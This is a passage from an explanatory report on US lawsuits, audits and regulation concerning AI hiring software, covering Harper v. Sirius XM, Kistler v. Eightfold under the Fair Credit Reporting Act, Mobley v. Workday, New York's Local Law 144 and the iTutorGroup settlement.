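Arshon Harper, a Black applicant for technology jobs, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM Radio in Michigan in August 2025, without a lawyer. In *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, he says the company turned him down for about 150 positions and interviewed him for only one. He attributes the rejections to its applicant-tracking software, made by iCIMS, which he says relied on stand-ins for race such as education and home address. Suing a single employer is simpler because it avoids most of the argument over whether a vendor's hundreds of customers share one practice. Harper still has to show that the software scored him, and that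 Black applicants as a group did worse because of it.

*Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, relies on consumer reporting law rather than adverse impact. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik claim that Eightfold, the vendor that compared its Match Score with nine language models, gathers information about applicants and scores their chances of success from 0 to 5. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like a company that sells credit reports or background checks. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act would then entitle applicants to notice, a copy of their report and a chance to correct mistakes. Eightfold denies collecting data as they describe.

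A plaintiff under this act doesn't need to know anyone's race or sex, or to compare selection rates. She can recover between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving that it kept her from getting a job. Winning would not establish that Eightfold's scores are fair, and a vendor could comply by sending notices and changing nothing else. But a copy of the report might give a rejected applicant a record of what the software concluded about her, which she usually lacks in a disparate-impact case. It is much more doubtful that the act covers an agent that reads only the résumé an applicant submitted, because the act's definitions depend on a company assembling or evaluating information to supply to others.

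None of these suits seems to be about a general-purpose language model working from a recruiter's open-ended instructions. The features in *Mobley* match and score applications. Workday expanded into conversational hiring software in 2026, according to UC Today's *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature*, but the company's November filings list only the three older features. Lawsuits lag behind products by years. Mobley filed his complaint in February 2023, so a case about an agent that rejected someone this autumn might not reach the same stage until 2030.

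### What each route has produced and cost

Local Law 144 has produced the only substantial collection of published impact ratios for hiring software in the United States. Before it took effect, outsiders could learn a vendor's ratios only if the vendor chose to release them. Employers that comply need an audit every year, while those that decide they are exempt pay nothing and don't have to disclose anything. An employer that publishes a poor ratio may also give a plaintiff her first piece of evidence. Requiring every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, why, would reduce this imbalance at little expense.

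The $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup is the clearest case of rejected applicants getting money. Divided equally among 200 people, it would come to $1,825 each before deductions. The EEOC took about 15 months to settle after filing suit, and it had an explicit rule to use as evidence.

*Mobley* has produced a legal theory that vendors take seriously and a way to obtain applicants' data despite contracts that restrict access to it. After nearly four years, it has not yet led to a payment, a public set of selection rates or a finding that any of Workday's features disadvantages anyone. Most applicants could not afford such a case unless lawyers financed it, because of the cost of experts and of obtaining data from hundreds of employers.

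Product changes are the hardest result to attribute to audits, agencies or lawsuits. Amazon's own staff found that an experimental hiring algorithm put women at a disadvantage, and the company abandoned it. The 2024 order cites this episode in support of Mobley. HireVue, which sells video interviews, announced in 2021 that it had dropped its analysis of applicants' faces, after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. The company said the feature had added little to its predictions. Vendors may well have altered other tools after a bad audit or a lawyer's warning, but they have good reason not to publish the figures from before the change.
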